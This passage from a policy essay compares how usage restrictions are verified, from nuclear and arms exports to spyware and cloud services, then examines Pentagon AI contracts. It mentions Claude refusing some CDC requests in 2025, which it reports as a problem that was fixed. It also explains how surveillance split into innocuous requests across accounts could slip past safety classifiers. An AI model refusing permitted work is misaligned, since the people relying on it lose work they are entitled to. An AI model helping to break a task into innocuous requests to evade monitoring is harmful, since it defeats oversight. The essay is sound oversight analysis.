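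The bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that a separate House proposal would bring state laws on frontier AI safety, including California's, under federal control.

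EU protection against retaliation for reporting violations of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, the same day the AI Office gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The protection depends on where a person works. An employee in California can report a violation to the AI Office, but EU law will not stop a Californian employer from firing them for it.

The European Commission's pages differ on whether a customer's employees can use the channel. Its main page refers to people connected to providers, while its *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* refers to "providers or deployers". Even if the police engineer can use the channel, the AI Office may have to refer the report to a national authority, because those authorities supervise most AI systems in use. The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, according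 to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so some conduct that a licence forbids may not yet violate the Act.

The police licence can supply some of the missing protection. In it, the contractor could promise not to punish anyone for using the inbox or enforce a secrecy agreement against them for it. The licence could expressly give employees the right to enforce that promise, and release money from escrow to an employee whom the contractor fires for reporting. But two companies cannot waive a government's secrecy rules. If the case file is classified, the engineer needs an inbox whose staff are cleared to read the report.

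## How restrictions on states have been verified

The police contractor is a private company, so the provider can sue it and a judge can order it to hand over its records. A government can classify the evidence, turn inspectors away at the border or claim immunity from a lawsuit. Suppliers have nevertheless attached restrictions to the reactors, weapons, spyware and cloud services they sell to governments. Governments that transfer prisoners have also asked the receiving governments for promises about how the prisoners will be treated.

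### Nuclear supplies and the move to international inspectors

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States sold India heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier obtained a right to inspect. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS. It said it had kept its promise because the explosion was peaceful. The claim had some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosions for digging and mining. Canada had warned India in 1971 that an explosion would put their cooperation at risk, but the 1956 agreement did not define "peaceful".

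Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days and ended it in 1976. By then India had the CIRUS reactor and could make fuel for it, and India ran the reactor until 2010.

A supplier with a right to inspect could verify little if it seldom used that right. Norway obtained the right to inspect when it sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water in 1959. A Norwegian inspector visited once, in 1961, when the heavy water was still in storage because Israel had not finished its reactor at Dimona. Norway asked for another inspection in the late 1980s, and Israel refused.

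The United States usually asked for more. Under a 1958 agreement with Japan, for example, it could review reactor designs, demand operating records and send its own inspectors. If Japan broke its promise, the United States could stop supplies and ask for its material back.

A country that inspects the reactors it has supplied may prefer not to find a breach, because it wants to sell more reactors and keep an ally. The recipient may suspect the inspectors of collecting commercial secrets, and its neighbours have little reason to believe a favourable report from the recipient's ally. A country that buys from three suppliers may also face three sets of inspectors with different rules.

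The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, allows the agency to take over inspections when the supplier and the recipient of nuclear material both ask. The United States, Japan and the agency signed the first agreement for such a transfer in 1963, and the United States made similar arrangements with many other countries. The agency's member states fund it jointly, and it chooses the inspectors, although a state can object to particular people. The inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements, and they use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. If the agency finds a breach, its board reports it to the UN Security Council.

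Later agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covered all of a country's nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed dust wiped from surfaces inside the plant and found that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. North Korea then refused them access to two other sites, and the agency's board reported the refusal to the Security Council in 1993.

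Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year during the 1980s and found the declared material in order. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors could check the material Iraq had declared but could not search for undeclared material. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up a new model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

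The transfer to the IAEA dealt with the supplier's conflict of interest and let the reviewer take its own measurements. But it gave the supplier little power once a reactor was running. For example, when the United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur power station, France took over in 1982.

### American checks on exported weapons

The United States still does most of the checking on the weapons it exports. A government that receives American arms promises to keep them secure, to use them only for agreed purposes such as self-defence, and not to pass them on without permission. The Defense Department monitors arms transferred between governments, and the State Department investigates possible breaches.

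GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, describes two levels of monitoring. Defence staff at an embassy must make at least one routine check each quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. For sensitive equipment, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, they must count every item by serial number and inspect the storage site once a year.

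Counting weapons can show that they are still in storage, but not how they have been used. GAO found in 2022 that the monitoring was not designed to detect the use of equipment for a forbidden purpose. In Guatemala, according to GAO, the Defense Department concluded that US-supplied jeeps had been used to intimidate US embassy officials. In a reply that US senators quoted in a statement published by Vote Smart, the department said that monitoring how other countries use transferred weapons in operations is "not feasible", citing the volume of weapons, a lack of staff and the danger of entering combat zones.

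The department's list of possible breaches contained 158 incidents in February 2025. News reports and social media had alerted officials to 12 of them, and recipients had reported 15, involving lost, modified or badly stored equipment. For 76 incidents, the list did not include the status or findings of the State Department's investigation. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 were more than three years old. In one closed case, an adversary had obtained equipment including an anti-tank missile, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated.

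Since 2019 the State Department has reported three breaches to Congress. The law requires the department to report promptly when a substantial breach "may have occurred", but officials said they usually waited until they had confirmed one. They also had no written procedure for deciding what to report.

Poor drafting has also caused problems with restrictions on states. In one case, officials suspected a foreign government of using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, but decided there was no breach because the agreement had not clearly limited how the government could use it.

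The law allows the United States to cut off a government that commits a substantial breach, and in one case it paused aid after an unauthorised transfer. But cutting off an ally also damages the alliance. US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved in 12 incidents that GAO selected for closer study, while those incidents were under investigation. A defence official told GAO that embassy staff might also keep quiet about badly stored night-vision devices to avoid upsetting the host government.

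The war in Ukraine made it difficult even to count equipment. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024) examined $1.699 billion of sensitive equipment. As of June 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of it, or 59 percent. Troops may have been carrying the equipment or may already have fired it, so an overdue inventory does not mean it was stolen. The evaluation did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons.

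American staff left Ukraine in February 2022, and the few who returned could not travel freely. The DoD Office of Inspector General checked who had counted the items in a sample of 174.

| Who counted the item | Share of sample |
|---|---|
| American staff, in a neighbouring country | 27% |
| American staff, in Ukraine | 9% |
| Ukrainian forces, in Ukraine | 42% |
| Nobody | 22% |

The Ukrainian forces had ten barcode scanners, none of them on the front line. Defense Department staff also recorded items late, entering 83 percent of the sample in the database only after the items had gone to Ukraine.

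The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the share of items with overdue inventories had fallen from 60 to 12 percent by May 2024. Record-keeping did improve, but partly because of a rule that lets a country at war count its own weapons. A barcode scan is harder to fabricate than a signature on a form, but the restricted party still does the scanning. For equipment that had reached Ukraine through another country, 30 percent of items had no inventory data at all.

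Checks became harder in Israel too. In November 2024 the department had records for only 44 percent of the sensitive items there, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News (2025). Investigators blamed wartime conditions and a shortage of staff.

For weapons that American companies sell directly, the State Department runs a separate programme called Blue Lantern. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that more than a third of the checks closed in fiscal year 2024 had unfavourable results, and that the share fell below a third the following year. These figures do not show how common misuse is, because officials choose many of the cases for their warning signs. Some checks take place before the government grants an export licence, when it can still stop the sale without having to recover anything.

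### Promises not to torture a returned prisoner

A government that wants to deport someone to a country known for torture sometimes asks that country for a diplomatic assurance, a promise not to harm the person. The conduct it forbids usually happens in a cell, and the main witness is a prisoner under the control of the country that made the promise.

The leading case concerns Omar Othman, a Jordanian cleric better known as Abu Qatada, whom Britain wanted to deport. In a 2005 memorandum, Jordan promised humane treatment for people Britain returned. An independent body could visit them in detention at least once a fortnight, speak to them in private and report to the British government. The two governments chose the Adaleh Centre, a Jordanian human rights organisation that Britain helped fund.

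In *Othman (Abu Qatada) v United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights listed eleven factors for judging such assurances:

1. whether the court has seen their terms
2. whether they are specific or vague
3. whether the person who gave them can bind the state
4. whether local authorities are likely to obey a promise made by the central government
5. whether the treatment they forbid is legal in the receiving state
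6. whether the receiving state is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights
7. how long and strong the relations between the two states are, and whether the receiving state has kept similar promises
8. whether diplomats or other monitors can objectively verify compliance, including through unrestricted access to the prisoner's lawyers
9. whether the receiving state has an effective system against torture, cooperates with international monitors and punishes torturers
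10. whether the receiving state has ill-treated this person before
11. whether the sending state's courts have examined the assurances

Objective verification is one factor among eleven, and a court can accept an assurance even if the monitor is weak. The judges acknowledged that the Adaleh Centre had less expertise than the leading international groups and no direct experience of this kind of monitoring, but they still thought its visits would help protect Othman. They also gave weight to the Jordanian king's support for the agreement, the close relations between the two countries and the public attention to the case, and concluded that Jordan was unlikely to torture him.

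The court still blocked the deportation because there was a real risk that his trial would use evidence obtained by torturing other people. Britain and Jordan then signed a treaty dealing with such evidence. Othman returned to Jordan in 2013, and a court there acquitted him the following year.

Amnesty International and other human rights groups argue that governments should not rely on these assurances, partly because the prisoner has good reason to lie to the monitor. If a monitor visits only one prisoner and then complains to the prison, the guards know who talked. The police engineer had the same problem when a reviewer visited only after receiving a report. The International Committee of the Red Cross reduces this risk in its own prison work by asking to see all the detainees, speaking to them in private and coming back later. A monitor with access to only one prisoner cannot take the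 first of these steps.

The other difficulty is that neither government wants the monitor to find torture. The receiving state would have broken its promise, and the sending state would have to admit that it had exposed the prisoner to torture. For example, Sweden sent Ahmed Agiza to Egypt in 2001 after receiving assurances. Swedish diplomats first visited him about five weeks later, and he told them that his captors had abused him. The Swedish government omitted this from its account to the UN Committee against Torture. The committee learned of it anyway and ruled in 2005 that Sweden had violated the Convention against Torture. It noted that the assurances provided no means of enforcement.

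Defenders of assurances can reply that Othman was far better known than Agiza, and that Jordan would have faced serious consequences for harming him. That is plausible, but it suggests that publicity protected him as much as the monitoring did, and an obscure prisoner would have much less publicity. In either case, the sending state cannot take the person back after handing him over.

### Spyware for use against serious crime only

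NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus that can secretly take over a phone and read its messages. Its contracts allow customers to use Pegasus only to prevent and investigate terrorism and other serious crime. NSO says that it does not ordinarily see whom its customers target. But it says that Pegasus keeps logs that customers cannot alter, that customers must hand over these logs if NSO investigates a complaint, and that NSO can shut down the system if they refuse.

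On paper, this resembles the police licence, with its complete log and its power to suspend the service. NSO reported in 2021 that it had cut off five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, losing more than $100 million in revenue. At the time it had 60 customers in 40 countries. But the arrangement had no independent reviewer. NSO decided which complaints to investigate, read the logs itself and chose what to publish, so outsiders could not tell whether the five were a large or small share of the customers that had broken their promise.

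Outsiders have detected the use of Pegasus, NSO's spyware, through evidence that neither NSO nor its customers controlled. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received suspicious text messages and forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that the links in them led to Pegasus. In 2019 WhatsApp detected attacks passing through its servers and notified about 1,400 people. Citizen Lab identified more than 100 of them as journalists, activists and other members of civil society. In 2021 Amnesty International examined 67 phones whose numbers appeared on a leaked list of possible targets, and found traces of Pegasus or attempts to install it on 37. NSO denied that the list showed its customers' targets.

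These findings establish that customers misused Pegasus, but only the logs could show how often. The remaining 1,300 or so people WhatsApp notified may have included genuine criminal suspects, and Amnesty chose phones it already had reason to suspect.

In August 2020 a lawyer for Princess Haya, who was in a custody dispute with the ruler of Dubai, received two warnings on the same day that someone might have hacked her phone. One came from a Citizen Lab researcher and the other from an adviser to NSO. The High Court in London later found that agents of the ruler had used Pegasus against the princess, her lawyers and others close to her. NSO said that it had ended the customer's contract. The company could therefore detect a breach and act on it, at least when the targets were prominent and outsiders had also noticed.

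NSO also faced pressure from outside its contracts. The US government restricted American exports to the company in 2021, and WhatsApp sued it successfully in California. WhatsApp had no contract with NSO's customers, but it could bring its own claim because it owned the servers. Most people whose phones Pegasus had attacked were in a much weaker position to sue.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

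Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers to use its cloud platform, Azure, for the mass surveillance of civilians. The Israeli Ministry of Defense accepted the same terms as other customers. In May 2025, after press reports and complaints from employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms. Microsoft also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a separate government cloud that other companies supplied.

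On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that, according to several people, an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, 2025). The Associated Press had also investigated the military's use of Microsoft products before the services were disabled (*Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025).

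Covington could read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. But neither Covington nor Microsoft opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised to respect its customers' privacy. The amount of storage was consistent with a huge archive of phone calls, but Covington could not tell from it what the files contained.

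The Guardian supplied the missing part. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not access. Microsoft combined their account with its own records and disabled the services without having seen any recordings. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026. This put the burden of explanation on the party that knew the facts, as the police licence does when a record is missing.

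The first review found nothing, but the second team had the Guardian's more precise allegations to guide its search. Staff in Israel may also have told headquarters too little. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper report that Microsoft examined whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use of its systems. The head of the subsidiary and several other managers left in 2026. If staff did tell headquarters too little, the May announcement was a false clearance, partly because Microsoft relied on people close to the customer.

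Covington was independent of the Israeli military but not of Microsoft, which chose it, set the limits of its access and summarised its findings for the public. By August this relationship may have favoured a thorough review, because finding nothing again would have been hard to defend if more recordings had emerged. A reviewer would have felt less of that pressure in a case that no newspaper had covered.

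The cut-off was also partial. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation, and helps protect Israel's networks from attack. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the decision an important first step and urged the company to review all its business with the Israeli authorities. Microsoft could not stop the ministry from continuing the surveillance with another provider. Press reports at the time said the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. By May 2026, some of Israel's defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*.

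The company has since created an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse of its technology. It is also reviewing how it handles security clearances in some countries outside the United States. The review may matter as much as the channel, because an employee with an Israeli clearance might know of a breach but be legally barred from telling headquarters.

### Comparing the cases

The most serious breaches came to light through evidence the state did not control, such as dust from a plant, a victim's phone or a journalist's source. When states reported on themselves, they mostly admitted lesser faults. This pattern is partly a selection effect, because a breach that left no outside evidence would probably still be secret.

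Verifiers did not always have both independence and access. Citizen Lab was independent of NSO and its customers, but it could examine only the phones that people brought to it. NSO could demand the logs, but it had a financial interest in what they showed. The IAEA came closest to having both, but it still missed the undeclared buildings in Iraq. The managed access rules for chemical weapons sites also help only inspectors who know which site to ask for.

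Whether a supplier could withdraw supply depended on what it had delivered. Microsoft could switch off a service in a day. Canada had no similar option after delivering a reactor. The police contractor runs the model on its own machines, so the model's provider is closer to Canada's position unless the model requires regular authorization to keep running. The same distinction matters for the Pentagon's AI contracts.

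Five selected cases can suggest conditions for successful verification but cannot prove them. Many of the cases are well documented because something went wrong, and they involve very different promises. The conditions also overlap, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, as with the reforms in Gujarat.

| Case | Access | Independence of reviewer | Evidence beyond the restricted party's control | Ability to withdraw supply |
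|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear supplies | None for CIRUS; regular visits to declared sites under the IAEA | Low when the supplier inspects; high under the IAEA | Samples, seals and cameras | Weak once a reactor is running |
| Exported US arms | Annual counts of sensitive items, often impossible in war | Independent of the recipient, but part of the supplier's government | Some press and intelligence reports; little on how recipients use the arms | Strong in law, but seldom used |
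| Assurances against torture | Private visits to one prisoner, if the state allows them | Doubtful, since both governments want a clean report | Very little, apart from publicity | None after the handover |
| NSO spyware | Logs on request, for NSO only | None within the contract; high for outside researchers | Infected phones and WhatsApp's servers | Strong, but costly for NSO |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft's business records, but no customer files | Independent of the ministry, but chosen by Microsoft | Storage records and press sources | Strong for services Microsoft hosts, though the customer can move |

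## What AI usage restrictions now in force allow anyone to check

When Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure, it could see how much data its customer stored but not what the files contained. The provider of an AI model may see every request its customer makes or none, depending on who runs the computers and who keeps the records.

### Three ways to supply a model

In the first setting, the provider hosts the model. The customer sends requests over the internet, and the provider's systems process the text of every one. For example, Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of its model Claude detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A provider that also stores the requests can go back to them after a complaint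 or let a reviewer read a sample, but even then it doesn't see what the customer does with the answers.

In the second setting, the provider sees much less, either because it keeps no records or because the model runs on a classified network. Under zero data retention, the provider stores no prompts or outputs after serving them. Customers have good reason to want this, since stored prompts can leak. Software can still block a forbidden request as it arrives. But if a journalist reports in June that the customer profiled people in March, the provider has no March requests to examine. If the customer kept its own log, the reviewer depends on a record that the restricted party controls.

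On a classified network, the provider can be left able to check even less. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring safeguard scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon let in a cleared reviewer, the risk scores would be a good place to start.

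The effect of this arrangement became clear during the war with Iran. In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Anthropic's model in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

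In the third setting, the provider publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model privately. A licence may forbid surveillance, but the provider doesn't see users' requests, can't cut off their access and may not know who has a copy. It will probably learn of a breach only from an insider, a leak or a victim. The police contractor also runs the model on its own machines, but its provider knows who the contractor is and can use the licence to require a log and a reviewer. A licence could require anonymous downloaders to keep a log too, but nobody would know whom to ask for it.

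| Setting | What the provider can see | What the provider can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with stored requests | Requests and answers, past and present | Block requests or suspend the account |
| Hosted, with zero data retention | Requests while the model is answering them | Block requests or suspend the account, with little evidence to justify it later |
| Classified network, as with Claude Gov | Nothing directly | End the contract or withhold the next model |
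| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Sue, if it finds out |

### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies differ both in what they forbid and in what the provider can see. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions, the company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

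An "any lawful use" term is a promise to obey the law, and such promises are hard to review. The customer initially decides what the law allows, and its legal advice may be secret. The law also has gaps. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully buy the location records of a million phones, then use a model to turn them into a description of each owner's week. If a court would find that lawful, a reviewer would have to report compliance.

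Google's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly gives the company no veto over lawful government operations. This does not necessarily stop Google from asking how the Pentagon uses its model, but Google could do little with the answer unless it could show that the use was illegal.

### OpenAI's terms of February and March 2026

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February, the same day the government announced its ban on Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and it added to them on 2 March. It announced three "red lines", but the published contract language is narrower than the announcement.

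| Announced limit | Published contract language | What a reviewer would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with listed laws. March: no intentional domestic surveillance | What the law allowed, and why staff ran the analysis |
| No directing autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | What the policy required for that weapon, and how much control a person had |
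| No high-stakes automated decisions | The model will not take decisions that need human approval under the same authorities | Which decisions needed approval, and whether anyone really gave it |

The weapons term depends heavily on policy that the Pentagon writes. It applies to a particular weapon only if a law, regulation or policy requires human control of that weapon. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published extracts only partly support this, because they give a date for one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous systems, but not for "law, regulation, or Department policy". OpenAI may be relying on terms it has not published.

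The March language is better in one important way, because it covers tracking people through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which would include the location records in the earlier example. But it says the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance, and explains this as a ban on "deliberate" tracking. A reviewer would therefore have to establish intent, as with the first draft of the police clause.

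The March text begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a lawyer could read in two ways. The Pentagon might be promising to avoid all domestic surveillance, as the law already encourages it to do, or only surveillance that the law forbids, in which case the new language adds less than it seems to. The second sentence, about purchased data, supports the first reading, because buying such data may be legal. The parties could have removed the ambiguity by adding "whether or not the law permits it".

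The simplest promise to check concerns who uses the model. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. A reviewer could check this largely from a list of accounts and the units they belong to. However, the affirmation appears in OpenAI's summary and not in the contract language the company quotes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is binding.

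### Verification by the seller

OpenAI claims that its setup lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the limits. The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps control of what it calls the safety stack, which includes classifiers that sort requests into permitted and suspicious ones. Engineers and researchers with security clearances also take part. This is an advantage over Claude Gov, whose provider cannot see the risk scores.

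OpenAI is independent of the Pentagon, but it is a party to the contract. Its 2025 agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million, and it has publicly said it is confident that the forbidden uses cannot happen. If it found a breach, it would have to choose between confronting a powerful customer and admitting that its assurance was wrong. Neither prospect would encourage it to look harder for breaches, though concern for its reputation may. The published terms do not provide for anyone outside the two parties to check OpenAI's conclusion.

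OpenAI's post also omits details that would show how much the company can verify: what share of requests the classifiers examine, who stores the flagged requests and for how long, and whether OpenAI's staff may read all of them. Without those details, the claim mostly describes monitoring tools and offers little assurance that the restrictions are being followed.

A more basic objection is that surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis. Suppose an analyst uploads two tables, one with phone numbers and times, the other with licence plates and places. The analyst asks the model to remove duplicates, then match rows that agree on time and place, then list the fifty most frequent matches. A company studying traffic might make the same three requests. The tables and requests contain no names and no mention of surveillance, so a classifier may not be able to tell whether the people are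 foreign soldiers or American protesters. Splitting the work between several accounts would make the surveillance even harder to recognise.

OpenAI answers that no single safeguard has to catch everything. It points to existing law, the contract, the classifiers and its own cleared staff working alongside the military. It adds that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to use the model for it. This last point is a reason to expect compliance, but not a way to verify it. The cleared staff are the strongest part of the answer, because someone who works with the analysts may know what the two tables are for.

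A contract amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, allows OpenAI engineers to work in settings such as combatant commands, where military staff plan and run operations. The engineers help the government install and use the system. They may well see a breach, but they depend on the goodwill of the people they would be reporting and might be unable to describe the breach to OpenAI colleagues who lack clearance.

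The cloud-only rule also has limits. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on a computer in the field (an edge device), such as one aboard a drone. The rule therefore makes it unlikely that OpenAI's model will steer a drone out of radio contact. But staff could still use the cloud model to choose targets beforehand and load the list into a weapon that runs on other software. OpenAI would see a request for a list, and the contract would forbid this use only if some law or policy required more human control than the staff had exercised.

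### Termination as the remedy

OpenAI says it "could terminate" the contract if the government breaks the terms, "as with any contract", and does not expect this to happen. OpenAI is better placed to carry out that threat than Anthropic was, because it operates the service and could presumably stop providing it. But termination is the only remedy OpenAI mentions in its post, so OpenAI, like the police contractor's provider, might overlook a small breach.

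Termination would also end OpenAI's ability to monitor the conduct. The Pentagon could run the same analysis on another company's model under an "any lawful use" term, where OpenAI's classifiers could not detect it. The post does not describe any smaller step, such as suspending one unit's account or reporting the breach to an inspector general. It also does not provide for telling the Americans affected.

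### Contracts that outsiders cannot read

OpenAI published only extracts of its agreement with the Pentagon. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records, and in September 2026 reported on more than 400 pages it had obtained about the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each company had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the pages include later amendments.

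The OpenAI amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which may describe the checks that OpenAI relies on, but the government blacked out the whole section. None of the papers released so far for Google or xAI has such a section. The government has not yet released the papers on their classified work, so this doesn't show that those companies have no oversight.

A dispute over one phrase shows how hard it is to establish what a contract says. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a document, numbered P00003, that would have had OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates". Refusals, in which the model itself declines a request, are one of the few limits that work even when the provider cannot see how the model is used, so a promise to minimise them would make enforcement depend more on monitoring.

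The Intercept had good reason to believe the document was the real contract. It had asked only for final versions, nothing in the release was marked as a draft, and a separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicated that OpenAI had accepted P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

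OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase when the Pentagon proposed it and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. Both denials are specific, and government offices sometimes release the wrong file. The Intercept also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The signed text would settle the matter, but the corresponding passage in the 27 February amendment is blacked out too, so the public has to rely on the two parties, one of which has already given two different answers.

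If the government's own lawyer can be unsure which version of the agreement is in force, a reviewer should first get the signed agreement and every amendment from both parties and compare the two sets. Otherwise, the public would learn very little from a report that the Pentagon had "complied with its agreement."

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has written a standard clause for AI purchases. An early draft would have licensed the government to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". The version GSA proposed in June pulled back from that, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

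The final clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law firm alert, the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply when a contractor uses a model only on its own internal systems. Formal rulemaking is to follow.

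The clause contains several of the supporting duties that make a restriction easier to check. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass the terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI. It must also document its compliance, including with attestations from its subcontractors. The restrictions protect government data, and all these duties fall on the contractor. Wiley mentions no matching duty on an agency to show how it has used the model.

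Two other features of the clause could make a provider's usage restrictions harder to enforce. First, the clause overrides any conflicting policy or terms of service, where providers usually put such restrictions. A ban on surveillance in those documents would survive only if it did not conflict with the clause, so a provider that cares about the ban should negotiate it into the contract. Second, the clause defines "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what its priorities are. Those are largely the records a reviewer of the agency's conduct would need. The clause is meant to safeguard government data, so the definition probably restricts what a provider may do with them.

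### Why the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". When the company refused, he designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The government later conceded that this last order had no statutory basis.

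The Pentagon argued that a private company should not hold a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and he warned that the company might alter the model or shut it off during combat. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or change a critical technology creates a risk to operations even if it has no wish to sabotage them.

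Anthropic replied that the limits reflected its own tests of Claude. It did not think the model was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also feared that, in surveillance, the model might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

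Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered, so the fear of a shut-off had little basis. The government later told the court that its real concern was what Anthropic might build into future versions. That worry is harder to dismiss, because Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. However, the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The complaint about the telephone call is also fair, because a commander who has to call a company for permission gives it a say in the operation, at least for the two forbidden uses.

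The Pentagon was also better able than Anthropic to check the other side's conduct. It and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. The tests might miss a carefully hidden fault, but Anthropic had no comparable way to check whether the Pentagon was following the usage policy.

### Two statutes and two rulings

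Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product.

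On 27 August 2026 the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under the first law. It held that the law is aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. It also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different AI supplier.

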